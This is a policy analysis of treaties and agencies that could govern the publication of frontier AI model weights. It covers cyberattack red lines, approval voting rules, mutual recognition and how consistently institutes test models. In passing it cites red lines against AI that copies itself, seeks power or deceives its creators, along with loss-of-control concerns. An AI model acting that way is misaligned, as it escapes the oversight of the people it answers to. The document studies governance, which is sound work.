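A treaty could require each party to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from publishing the weights of a model that meets a defined trigger. Publishing would mean giving the weights to anyone whom a party has not vetted and bound to keep them secure. A model would meet the trigger if a designated institute, testing it before publication, got it to build working attacks on at least three of ten programs listed in an annex, without human help and for less than $10,000 of computing per program. An attack would count as working if it ran the attacker's code on a fully updated copy of the program. The institute would test the model without its safeguards, with suitable tools and documents, and after up to $1 million of further training. The ban would not apply if a model that anyone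 can download already met the trigger. The numbers and the annex would lapse after twelve months unless the parties renewed or replaced them. A party accused of a breach would have to reply within five days, and two-thirds of the other parties could then declare a breach.

Paragraph 5 leaves room for a tier of approved researchers, and paragraph 7 prevents an accused state from vetoing the finding.

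GLM-5.3 is a good borderline case, although nobody has run these exact tests on it. The best public evidence is the attack on Firefox by Ament and colleagues, which worked on fully updated copies and cost about $1,000, well under the limit. But the reported attack read a visitor's files and did not run the attacker's code, so it would not count. Even if it did count, the clause requires three programs, and six versions of Firefox are only one. On this evidence, Zhipu could publish the weights.

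Small changes to the clause's wording would change whether the Firefox attack counts. If the clause counted theft of private files, GLM-5.3 would have one of the three required attacks. If it counted only flaws unknown to the software's maker, the attack would again be excluded, because the model worked backwards from published fixes that users had not yet received. The harm to the victim is the same either way. Negotiators would have to argue over such details for every program in the Annex, and governments with a strong model about to launch would know which wording suited them.

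Timing is another problem. Zhipu published the weights in August, and the Firefox result appeared in October. Paragraph 2 counts only tests done before publication, so China would have complied with the clause even if the October attack had met every condition. Counting later tests would hold states responsible for attack methods that nobody had discovered when they allowed the release. Paragraph 2's rule is fairer and easier to obey, but it rewards a government whose institute tests carelessly. Paragraph 3 reduces that problem a little by specifying how hard the institute must try.

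The exception in paragraph 4 would probably not have helped Zhipu, since Kimi K3 had never managed to run code of the attacker's choice in official tests. But if a developer outside the treaty had published a model that met the trigger, every member's developers could have done the same. The exception keeps members from having to hold back models while their citizens download foreign equivalents, but it also makes the rule only as strict as the most permissive capable country outside the treaty.

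Under paragraph 6, the prohibition ends if members cannot agree on new numbers. That default suits cybersecurity, where patches gradually make old attacks harmless. A clause on biological weapons should probably stay in force until members replace it instead, since defences against a new pathogen could take years to develop.

### Texts that restrict development

Most existing treaty drafts regulate model training and affect the publication of weights only by implication. The MIRI draft is the most detailed. None of its articles forbids publishing weights, but several would affect open-weight models.

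| Provision of the MIRI draft | What it restricts | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV, paragraph 1 | Bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ | Developers cannot publish models that they may not train |
| Article IV, paragraph 2 | Requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve training above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors approve the training, not the publication |
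| Article V | Puts any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility | Limits where people can run the largest downloaded models |
| Article VIII, paragraph 4 | Bans sharing or publishing prohibited research | Covers new training methods, not weights as such |
| Appendix B | Suggests that the United States and China agree standards for open weights and testing | Covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but does not bind anyone |

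Article V may matter most in practice. Anyone running Kimi K3 on the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends would presumably need to use a monitored facility. Users would still have the weights, but it would be harder to run the model undetected. This control would not cover smaller models.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty cannot stop people from using weights that are already public. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ threshold, many of them open. The treaty's limit on further training is meant to prevent large modifications to such models. They also say that governments should act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because governments would then have to control use as well as training. The world may be getting close to that point for cyberattacks. Anthropic has already trained Claude Mythos Preview,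 and nothing in the articles expressly prevents it from publishing the weights after the treaty takes effect, so a government that adopted the MIRI draft would still need a separate clause on release.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), works similarly. It would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development, using a threshold that Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ FLOP. Member states would meet at least once a year to revise the threshold.

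Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let development above a compute threshold continue as long as it passes inspection. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and audit models during development, while accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause development. The proposal mentions weights in requiring developers to protect them from theft and in noting that government auditors may need to examine them directly.

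The conditional treaty could cover the release of model weights if auditors counted malicious use of downloaded copies as a risk. But a pause in development is the wrong remedy for many open-weight cases, because a model can be safe enough to run as a monitored online service and still be too dangerous to publish. The treaty would work better if auditors judged further development and publication separately.

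The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced two statements that address red lines. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, called for national rules and international cooperation to enforce them. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the red lines include bans on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power or deceive their creators. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, adds that developers must show their own governments that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross such lines. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance. "Deploy" could easily include publishing weights, but a treaty drafter should say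 so explicitly, since some developers will argue that they only share a file and other people deploy it.

Loss of control, the main concern behind the Beijing lines, may belong in a treaty on development rather than one on release. Tse and colleagues left it out of their analysis of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That could change with a model able to copy itself across the internet, which would be harder to contain if anyone could start it.

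### Texts that restrict release

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closer to a rule on publication. One of its example red lines would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. This includes AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Another example would ban the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The Call does not endorse any particular line.

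A third example of a red line would forbid developing AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. Read literally, this could prohibit every powerful open-weight model, including many harmless ones, because nobody can switch off all the downloaded copies, even though each owner can switch off their own. The red line's supporters probably do not intend this, and a treaty would need to specify whether the shutdown requirement applies to each running copy or to the model as a whole.

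Z.ai signed the call but could still publish GLM-5.3 without contradicting its signature, because the call leaves the definitions to later negotiations between scientists and diplomats. According to the call, any treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, reliable ways to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

Those negotiations have mostly produced agreement on which subjects to cover. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that came up at an international roundtable, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and notes that participants did not fully agree on specific lines. Organisers of the global call report that much the same areas came up at all their workshops. This is encouraging, but "cyberattacks" covers everything from a convincing scam email to an attack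 on a power grid, and the hard part of drafting the treaty is deciding where in that range the prohibition begins.

The global call asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety from November 2026, sets no common risk limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, but according to the global call, their definitions of critical abilities still need to be harmonised and strengthened.

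## An international agency that approves or refuses releases

Unlike a red line, an agency with release authority could weigh the circumstances of each release, such as whether defenders have finished patching or whether a substitute model is already public. But states would have to trust the agency's judgement, which governments and companies would try to influence.

No such agency exists, so the deadlines and voting numbers below are invented.

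### From notice to publication

A developer would begin by notifying the agency that it plans to publish a model. If this requirement applied to models above a low compute threshold, developers would know before training whether they needed approval. The notice would probably go through the developer's government, which would also have to make it illegal to publish a model without approval. Early notice would give testers time to reserve computing power and prepare tasks before the model is finished.

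The agency could test models in its own laboratory, pay private auditors, or rely on national AI safety institutes. Its own laboratory would be the most independent option but would take years to staff. Auditors could start sooner, but they would have a reason to please developers if developers chose their own auditors. The national institutes already have the skills, and the British and American ones needed only a week to publish findings on Kimi K3. But China and the United States might each reject a refusal based on the other's tests. One compromise is a team drawn from three institutes, one from the developer's country and two chosen by lot.

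Testers need more access than ordinary customers get, because they have to try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They could do this with their own copy of the weights or on the developer's machines. Holding copies is riskier, because an agency that stored every model it refused would be an obvious target for thieves.

States may also object to letting foreigners inspect their companies' models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of possible institutions, notes that inspections under a high-stakes agreement could reveal state secrets to adversaries. It suggests that security rules could solve part of the problem, and that automated monitoring might allow close inspection without exposing secrets. The problem is smaller when a developer wants to publish the weights, because it has little reason to hide them unless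 the agency refuses the release. It may still want to protect its training methods.

Testing on the developer's machines avoids making a second copy of the weights, but the developer could show testers a weaker model than the one it later publishes. To prevent this, testers can record the hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. After publication, anyone can check that the published file has the same hash. The agency would still have to keep some test results secret, since a detailed report on a model's best cyberattacks would help attackers.

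The agency also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a state that favours a release can get it by stalling the tests, and nobody can reverse the release. If it counts as refusal, a state that opposes a release can block it in the same way. Refusal is the safer default for models that early tests have flagged as dangerous, because the agency can still approve them later. Approval makes more sense for the rest. Testing could also pass to another institute after a missed deadline, so that stalling delays the decision by only a few weeks.

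A board of member states could make the final decision. Whether the board votes to approve a release or to refuse it matters as much as the size of the majority required. If the board can't reach that majority, the model stays private when the vote is to approve, but the developer can publish when the vote is to refuse. The table shows the possible results for a board of 15 members, including the United States and China, if everyone votes.

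| Voting rule | Votes that can stop a release | Votes that can let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to approve | 8 | 8 |
| Two-thirds to approve | 6 | 10 |
| Two-thirds to refuse | 10 | 6 |
| Majority to approve, with American and Chinese vetoes | 1, if cast by either power | 8, including both powers |
| Majority to refuse, with American and Chinese vetoes | 8, including both powers | 1, if cast by either power |

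If the United States and China could each veto approvals, either could block every strong release from the other, even for purely commercial reasons. If they could instead veto refusals, each could protect its own developers, and the agency could reliably refuse only models from other countries.

Requiring a vote of two-thirds of the board's members to overturn the testers' finding would leave less room for political bargaining. The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies a stronger version of this rule to trade disputes. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winning side, agree to reject it.

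A developer whose release is refused should be able to appeal, and so should a state that fears an approved release. An appeal against an approval has to suspend publication, or the weights will be public before anyone hears the case. To discourage appeals meant only to cause delay, the treaty could require support from four board members and a ruling within 20 days. The treaty should also say who appoints the judges and what happens if states cannot agree on them. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

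Some developers would do better to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, and apply again. The agency could also approve a release with conditions, such as a head start for defenders or access only for vetted researchers, as in the tiers Özcan and colleagues propose.

An approval would cover one file, identified by its hash. The agency could not usefully withdraw the approval after publication, even if new dangers emerged, as they did about two months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3. It also could not examine every version that users later fine-tune and share. Refusals, however, can expire, and the agency should review them regularly and whenever a similar model becomes public elsewhere.

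### What the main proposals would allow

None of the main proposals sets out a procedure like this for model weights. The closest is the Advanced AI Governance Organization described by Ho and colleagues, which would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could involve audits, certifications and licences. A licence could cover the publication of weights, but they do not propose that specifically, and they leave open how intrusive the monitoring should be. They also describe a Commission on Frontier AI, which would only assess the science and advise governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

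The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have far more power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 version of the proposal by Miotti and Wasil, in which only MAGIC could develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC would control the release of these models because nobody else could lawfully build them. The threshold is low by current standards, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was trained with about five times as much compute. A similar plan would give an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory sole control of models above 10²³ FLOP and ban all development above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

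In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority they proposed could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. If "deployment" includes publishing weights, it could also restrict their release. OpenAI's leaders wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold.

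OpenAI's 2026 proposals give an international body less power. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, relays a report that in May the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, proposed a network linking the American testing centre, CAISI, with its foreign counterparts. He again cited the IAEA and wanted a global body that included China. But the only compulsory step in the report is an American government requirement that the most powerful models be tested before companies deploy them. In September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI, including AI that can improve itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Standards could specify how an agency should test a model, but they would not give it the power to refuse a release.

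The more recent treaty drafts also focus on development. The draft from Scher and colleagues comes closest to an application procedure, with its advance approval of large training runs.

| Proposal | Main power of the international body | Release authority over weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, Governance Organization (2023) | Standards, and perhaps audits and licences | Not explicitly |
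| MAGIC (2023) | Sole right to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, over its own models |
| OpenAI's leaders (2023) | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment | Yes, if deployment includes publication |
| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Safety institutes can pause development | No |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Approval of large training runs | No |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Links between national testing bodies | No |
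| OpenAI (September 2026) | Technical standards | No |

### What the UN and China have built

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI governance, both set up by a General Assembly resolution, and neither can approve or refuse a release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, first met in Geneva in July. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

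At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, an evaluation system and minimum requirements for oversight, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* reports. A release agency would need all of these, but it would also need the power to stop a developer from publishing, which is not on his list. The call does not bind any state, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

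Guterres repeated the call to the Security Council the next day. The council can impose obligations on every UN member without a new treaty. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle impose a similar requirement for dangerous model weights, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto such a resolution.

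China has sponsored an organisation outside the UN system, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Yicai (2026) reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and that China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States. As of 9 November, China had ratified the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running.

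According to Magliveras, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include helping members build AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and coordinating national rules and technical standards. It has no listed power to inspect models, license releases or punish members. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules without a new treaty, but it would need a much clearer mandate to control releases. One of its functions is to encourage joint work on open-source AI, so its members may not want it to restrict open weights.

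WAICO's voting rules are still a useful model. Its Council needs two-thirds of members for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With all 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. No state has a veto under these rules, which suits a body for cooperation, but the United States and China would probably hesitate to let 18 of 38 states block one of their companies' releases. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO can start quickly but with very few members. A release agency that started this way would have little effect unless its early members included the countries with the strongest developers.

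### Whether an agency could keep up

Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is usually slow, while frontier AI changes quickly and unpredictably. They suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a smaller group of leading AI states deal with urgent risks first. A release agency would also have to keep up with individual applications.

The founding treaty can make rule changes easier by leaving out technical details. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left out the details of nuclear inspections, which each country later agreed with the IAEA. An AI treaty could similarly set the agency's powers, voting rules and appeals, and let a technical committee update the tests every few months. States would then have to accept changes they had not individually ratified.

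If the agency had 10 days to check an application's paperwork, 45 to test the model, 15 to decide and 20 to hear any appeal, a full review would take 90 days. That would nearly double the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model. The delay would be a serious drawback for users who depend on open weights, and it would help companies that sell closed models unless they had to wait for approval too.

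Three measures would reduce the harm caused by a delayed release. Defenders could use the model during the review, which would give them time to patch vulnerabilities before the weights are released. The developer could sell access online while it waited, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 for part of July, provided the online service was safe enough. The agency could also clear most models within days and reserve the full review for those that early tests flag.

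The workload seems manageable if the threshold is sensible. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, including models from earlier years. If 60 models a year needed the full 45-day test, the agency would be testing seven or eight at a time. The number of models could rise quickly as training gets cheaper, or if many developers submit modified versions of the same model.

### Who would control the agency

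Industry could gain too much influence over the agency, which is known as regulatory capture. The agency would need advice from people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. Developers of closed models would benefit if it refused their free competitors, while open-weight developers would push for lenient tests. Companies could also gain influence through funding. WAICO can accept contributions from corporations if its Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A release agency could instead rely on compulsory contributions from members and fixed fees that do not depend on the outcome. It could also bar testers from taking jobs with applicants for some years, though this would make recruitment harder.

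Governments may be harder to keep from influencing the agency's decisions. A member could trade its vote on a model for a concession on chips or tariffs, or oppose a release to protect a domestic company. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make this easier to detect, but the agency would have to withhold details that could help attackers. Letting the testers' finding stand by default would also help, because a state would then need many allies to overturn it.

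Even honest officials might refuse too many releases. Everyone would know who approved a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice the loss if officials refused one that would have helped hospitals or small businesses. Expiry dates and a duty to estimate the benefits of release would help counter this bias, as would a requirement to show that a refusal would delay attackers, given the substitutes available to them.

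Another objection is that refusals concentrate power. The developer of a refused model can keep using it, as can the developer's government if it has access. Everyone else has to do without it or accept whatever access the developer offers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused this kind of dispute even though no agency was involved. China was excluded from early access, and the research firm IDC China warned that this could leave the country a generation behind the West in AI defences, according to DigitalToday.

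An agency could make its refusal of a release conditional on all members getting access to the model for defense. Ho and colleagues propose a separate body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, that could offer access to advanced AI as a reward for joining a system of common rules. They admit that the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology, because it is hard to share general-purpose models for peaceful uses only. Giving members access through a monitored service is safer than sharing copies, but it leaves them dependent on whoever runs the service.

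MAGIC would concentrate power much further, because its governors would control both the most capable models and the right to build new ones. An agency limited to publication decisions would have no models of its own and could not stop anyone from developing one. It would therefore be less dangerous if the wrong people gained influence over it, but the most powerful models would stay with the companies and governments that already have them.

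## Mutual recognition of national release approvals

Under mutual recognition, a national regulator would decide on each release, and the other members would agree to rely on its work. Governments already have arrangements like this for medicines and aircraft.

States can rely on one another to different degrees. A regulator that recognises foreign test data accepts another country's measurements, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, but draws its own conclusion. A regulator that recognises foreign inspections accepts a foreign official's report on how a company works, such as whether a developer filtered its training data. Recognising final approvals requires the most trust, because a model that France cleared for publication would automatically be cleared in Japan.

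### Medicines

The European Union and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, has inspected a factory in Ohio, European authorities do not normally inspect it again. Since 2019, EU importers have also been able to skip their own tests on American-made human medicines if the manufacturer tested and certified the batch. The agreement does not cover marketing approvals, so a company still has to persuade each side separately that a new drug is safe and effective. Each side may also still inspect factories in the other's territory at any time.

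Even this limited agreement took a long time. The two sides signed a first version in 1998 but never fully implemented it. Officials had been working together since May 2014, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *US and EU enter Mutual Recognition Agreement for drug manufacturing inspections*, and the current version took effect in November 2017. The EU accepted the FDA as equivalent in June 2017, but the FDA had to assess each EU country's regulator. It did not accept Germany's until June 2019, and accepted the last, Slovakia's, that July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The two sides added veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing EU regulators for these medicines in May 2026. The agreement still does not apply to human vaccines.

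If AI regulators started assessing each other now and worked at the same pace, they would finish in early 2032, many generations of models later. They could go faster, because only a few countries have developers near the frontier. They could also start with a small group, as the EU and the United States did in 2017, and add others as they qualified.

Regulators of cancer drugs share more of their work. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company applies to several regulators at about the same time. The regulators discuss the application on regular calls and usually show each other their questions before sending them to the company. Each regulator still reviews the application and decides for itself. According to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, the United States, Australia and Canada all approved the first application, but Canada approved it for a slightly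 different use. The other partners are now Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Patients in smaller markets seem to benefit from Project Orbis. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* compares Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs. The delay between a company's American and Australian applications was 395 days shorter for Orbis drugs, and the delay for Canada was 165 days shorter. Reviews of Orbis drugs were 77 days shorter in Canada and 120 days shorter in Switzerland, but 23 days longer in Australia and 50 days longer in Brazil. Orbis favours unusually promising drugs, which may explain some of the improvement. The cooperation also takes a lot of staff time. One of the first applications required 21 meetings, according to *Advancing accelerated regulatory review with Real-Time Oncology Review*.

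AI regulators could copy much of Project Orbis, in which drug regulators from several countries review the same cancer drug at the same time. A developer would submit one model to several institutes, which would divide up the tests and compare results. However, regulators in Orbis can reach different decisions because an American approval does not put a drug in Canadian pharmacies. Published model weights can be downloaded anywhere, so the first regulator to approve publication would in effect decide for every country.

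### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's approvals more heavily. The country with jurisdiction over an aircraft's designer, known as the state of design, examines the design and issues a type certificate. Other countries then validate the certificate by examining the features they consider new or risky and accepting the first regulator's findings on the rest. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates them.

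The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, audits how well each state oversees aviation, and publishes the results. It does not certify aircraft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) explains that large markets give these standards their force. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies.

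Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and damaged trust in the FAA. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's staff before certifying the plane, and foreign regulators had mostly accepted the FAA's findings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

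After the second crash, other countries stopped waiting for the FAA and grounded the plane themselves. China did so the next day, EASA a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, but EASA and Canada carried out their own reviews and cleared it in January 2021 with extra conditions, such as letting pilots switch off a stall warning triggered by a faulty sensor. China did not approve the changes until December 2021. European officials also examined later Boeing designs, such as the 777X, more closely. Regulators kept the system of certification by the state of design, but they checked more of the FAA's work themselves.

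Delegation would create the same problem for AI. If a national regulator approves a model after reading only the developer's test results, every country that recognises the approval inherits the developer's mistakes. An agreement should therefore list the tests that a regulator must run itself. ICAO-style audits would not be enough, because they assess a country's oversight in general and could easily miss a flaw in one product. Withdrawing recognition would also be less effective than it was for the 737 MAX, which countries could keep out of their airspace within days of losing confidence in the FAA. A country that lost confidence in an AI regulator could only reject its future approvals, because attackers would still have the weights that had already been released.

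### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues want to adapt the aviation system to AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies or models. This is called jurisdictional certification. To qualify, a country would have to write the standards into law and show that its regulator could enforce them. In one version, the law would require licences for:

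- developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Members would enforce the system by banning imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish violations because each hopes that another will bear the cost. If the bans applied automatically, governments would have to organise to avoid punishing a violator.

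The IAIO would also see fewer secrets than an agency that tested models itself, because national regulators would deal with the companies. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The proposal has no specific rule on open weights, although licensed companies would have to follow guidance on sharing models. Treaty drafters could add one by limiting certification to countries that forbid developers to publish models above a capability threshold without approval. The IAIO would then check whether each country's regulator enforced that rule, but would not decide on individual releases.

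Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. If a phone manufacturer uses an open-weight model from an uncertified country to write some of a phone's code, the finished phone may show no sign of this, so customs officials would have to rely on records from the manufacturer and all its suppliers. A ban on AI services sold directly from uncertified countries would be much easier to enforce. It would also hurt the developers themselves, if they sell subscriptions abroad.

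Trade law probably allows such bans if they protect safety or national security and are not disguised protectionism, according to an appendix to the proposal. A government that banned a Chinese model but allowed an equally dangerous American one could have trouble defending the difference.

### What recognition can do about downloads

An importing country can stop unapproved pills at the border and refuse to let an unapproved aircraft land, but it has no comparable way to stop a download of model weights. Even if it blocked the main download sites, attackers could use the model from another country, so refusing approval after the weights are published gives its hospitals and banks little protection.

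Recognition can protect other members only if it begins before the weights are published. A treaty could require the home regulator to share its test results and wait, perhaps 14 days, before its approval took effect. If another member objected, a joint team would repeat the disputed tests. The home regulator would still make the final decision, but would have to explain publicly any disagreement with the team. Letting every member block a release would turn mutual recognition into an international agency with a veto for each state.

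Members would still have some influence over developers through their markets:

| Measure | What members could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Accept one set of results, so developers avoid repeated testing | Developers can publish without taking part |
| Hosting rules | Let data centres and download sites offer only approved models | Copies remain available elsewhere |
| Procurement | Let public bodies buy only products that use approved models | Private users can choose other models |
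| Market access | Stop developers that publish without approval from selling other services | Little effect on developers with few foreign customers |

These measures mostly affect people who obey the law, since criminals will not check whether a model has a certificate. The measures are useful mainly because they give developers a reason to seek approval. Moonshot, for instance, also sells access to its models, so it would lose money if members closed their markets to it. Losing market access would matter less to a developer with government funding, and not at all to someone who publishes anonymously.

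Hosting rules would have more effect on the largest models, such as Kimi K3, than on smaller ones, which run on equipment that people already own. Many users of the largest models would have to rent hardware from a data centre that members might regulate.

Mutual recognition works better for closed models than for open-weight ones because their release can be reversed. A country can block a foreign chatbot or require changes to it, and the developer can withdraw it everywhere if a regulator finds a problem. Recognition would save the developer from repeating tests in each market, much as it does for medicines. Governments could start with closed models and learn how far to trust each other's regulators before relying on them for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

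### How closely the institutes' tests agree

Recognizing another country's test data only makes sense if different institutes get similar results for the same model. Ten AI safety institutes and government offices have been working toward such consistency in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China, which has the strongest open-weight developers, is not a member.

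The network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, is the best public evidence on agreement. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results:

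| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | How it ran the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples and basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples and basic instructions |

The mathematics results at first differed by more than five points. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed this, the results were within two points of each other.

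The gap on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The American team spent more time improving its instructions, and the model scored over nine points higher than in the British test. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a red line at 80, the American institute would have forbidden publication and the other two would have allowed it. A regulator that wanted to approve a model could get a lower score by putting less effort into the test.

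Later exercises did not repeat this comparison. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, but not the United States. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes helped judge the results, so the scores cannot show whether institutes working separately would agree.

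That exercise did show that agents are hard to grade. The organisers compared human judgements with those of two AI models, which can grade thousands of attempts cheaply. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one case, people failed an agent for starting a harmful task before pausing to ask a question, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. Human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same behaviour.

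Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part, using two open-weight models and 119 hacking exercises. They agreed on standard settings and then changed them one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but when testers raised the randomness of one model's answers from the lowest to the highest setting they tried, its average score on the easier set of exercises fell by about 39%. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so some of those failures may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

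Test results also depend on chance. For 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier set, one of the models succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A regulator that allowed one attempt could reach a very different conclusion from one that allowed ten. In many cyberattacks the attacker can keep trying, so for these a treaty should count a task as solved if the model succeeds even once in a fixed number of attempts.

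The network has started to standardise its methods, and published guidance on automated testing in July 2026. The guidance may reduce accidental differences in testing, but the institutes also need access to models before release. According to reports in September, Britain's institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House did not disclose the test measures when it completed its voluntary review framework in August (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so foreign regulators cannot judge whether the review is equivalent to their own. More governments now want compulsory tests. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for them, along with a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch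 government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### How to stop developers from picking the easiest regulator

If every member accepts every other member's approvals, developers have a reason to apply wherever approval is easiest, a practice called regulator shopping. Governments may encourage it, because a lenient regulator attracts investment to its own country, while a dangerous release puts every country at risk. Trager and colleagues warn that such competition could become a "race to the bottom".

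A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the rules matter. Suppose ten regulators make mistakes independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets approval | Chance that a safe model does not |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned regulator decides | 5% | 10% |
| Approval from any one of the ten is enough | 40% | Almost 0% |
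| Approval from any two of the ten is enough | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Two regulators chosen by lot must both approve | 0.25% | 19% |

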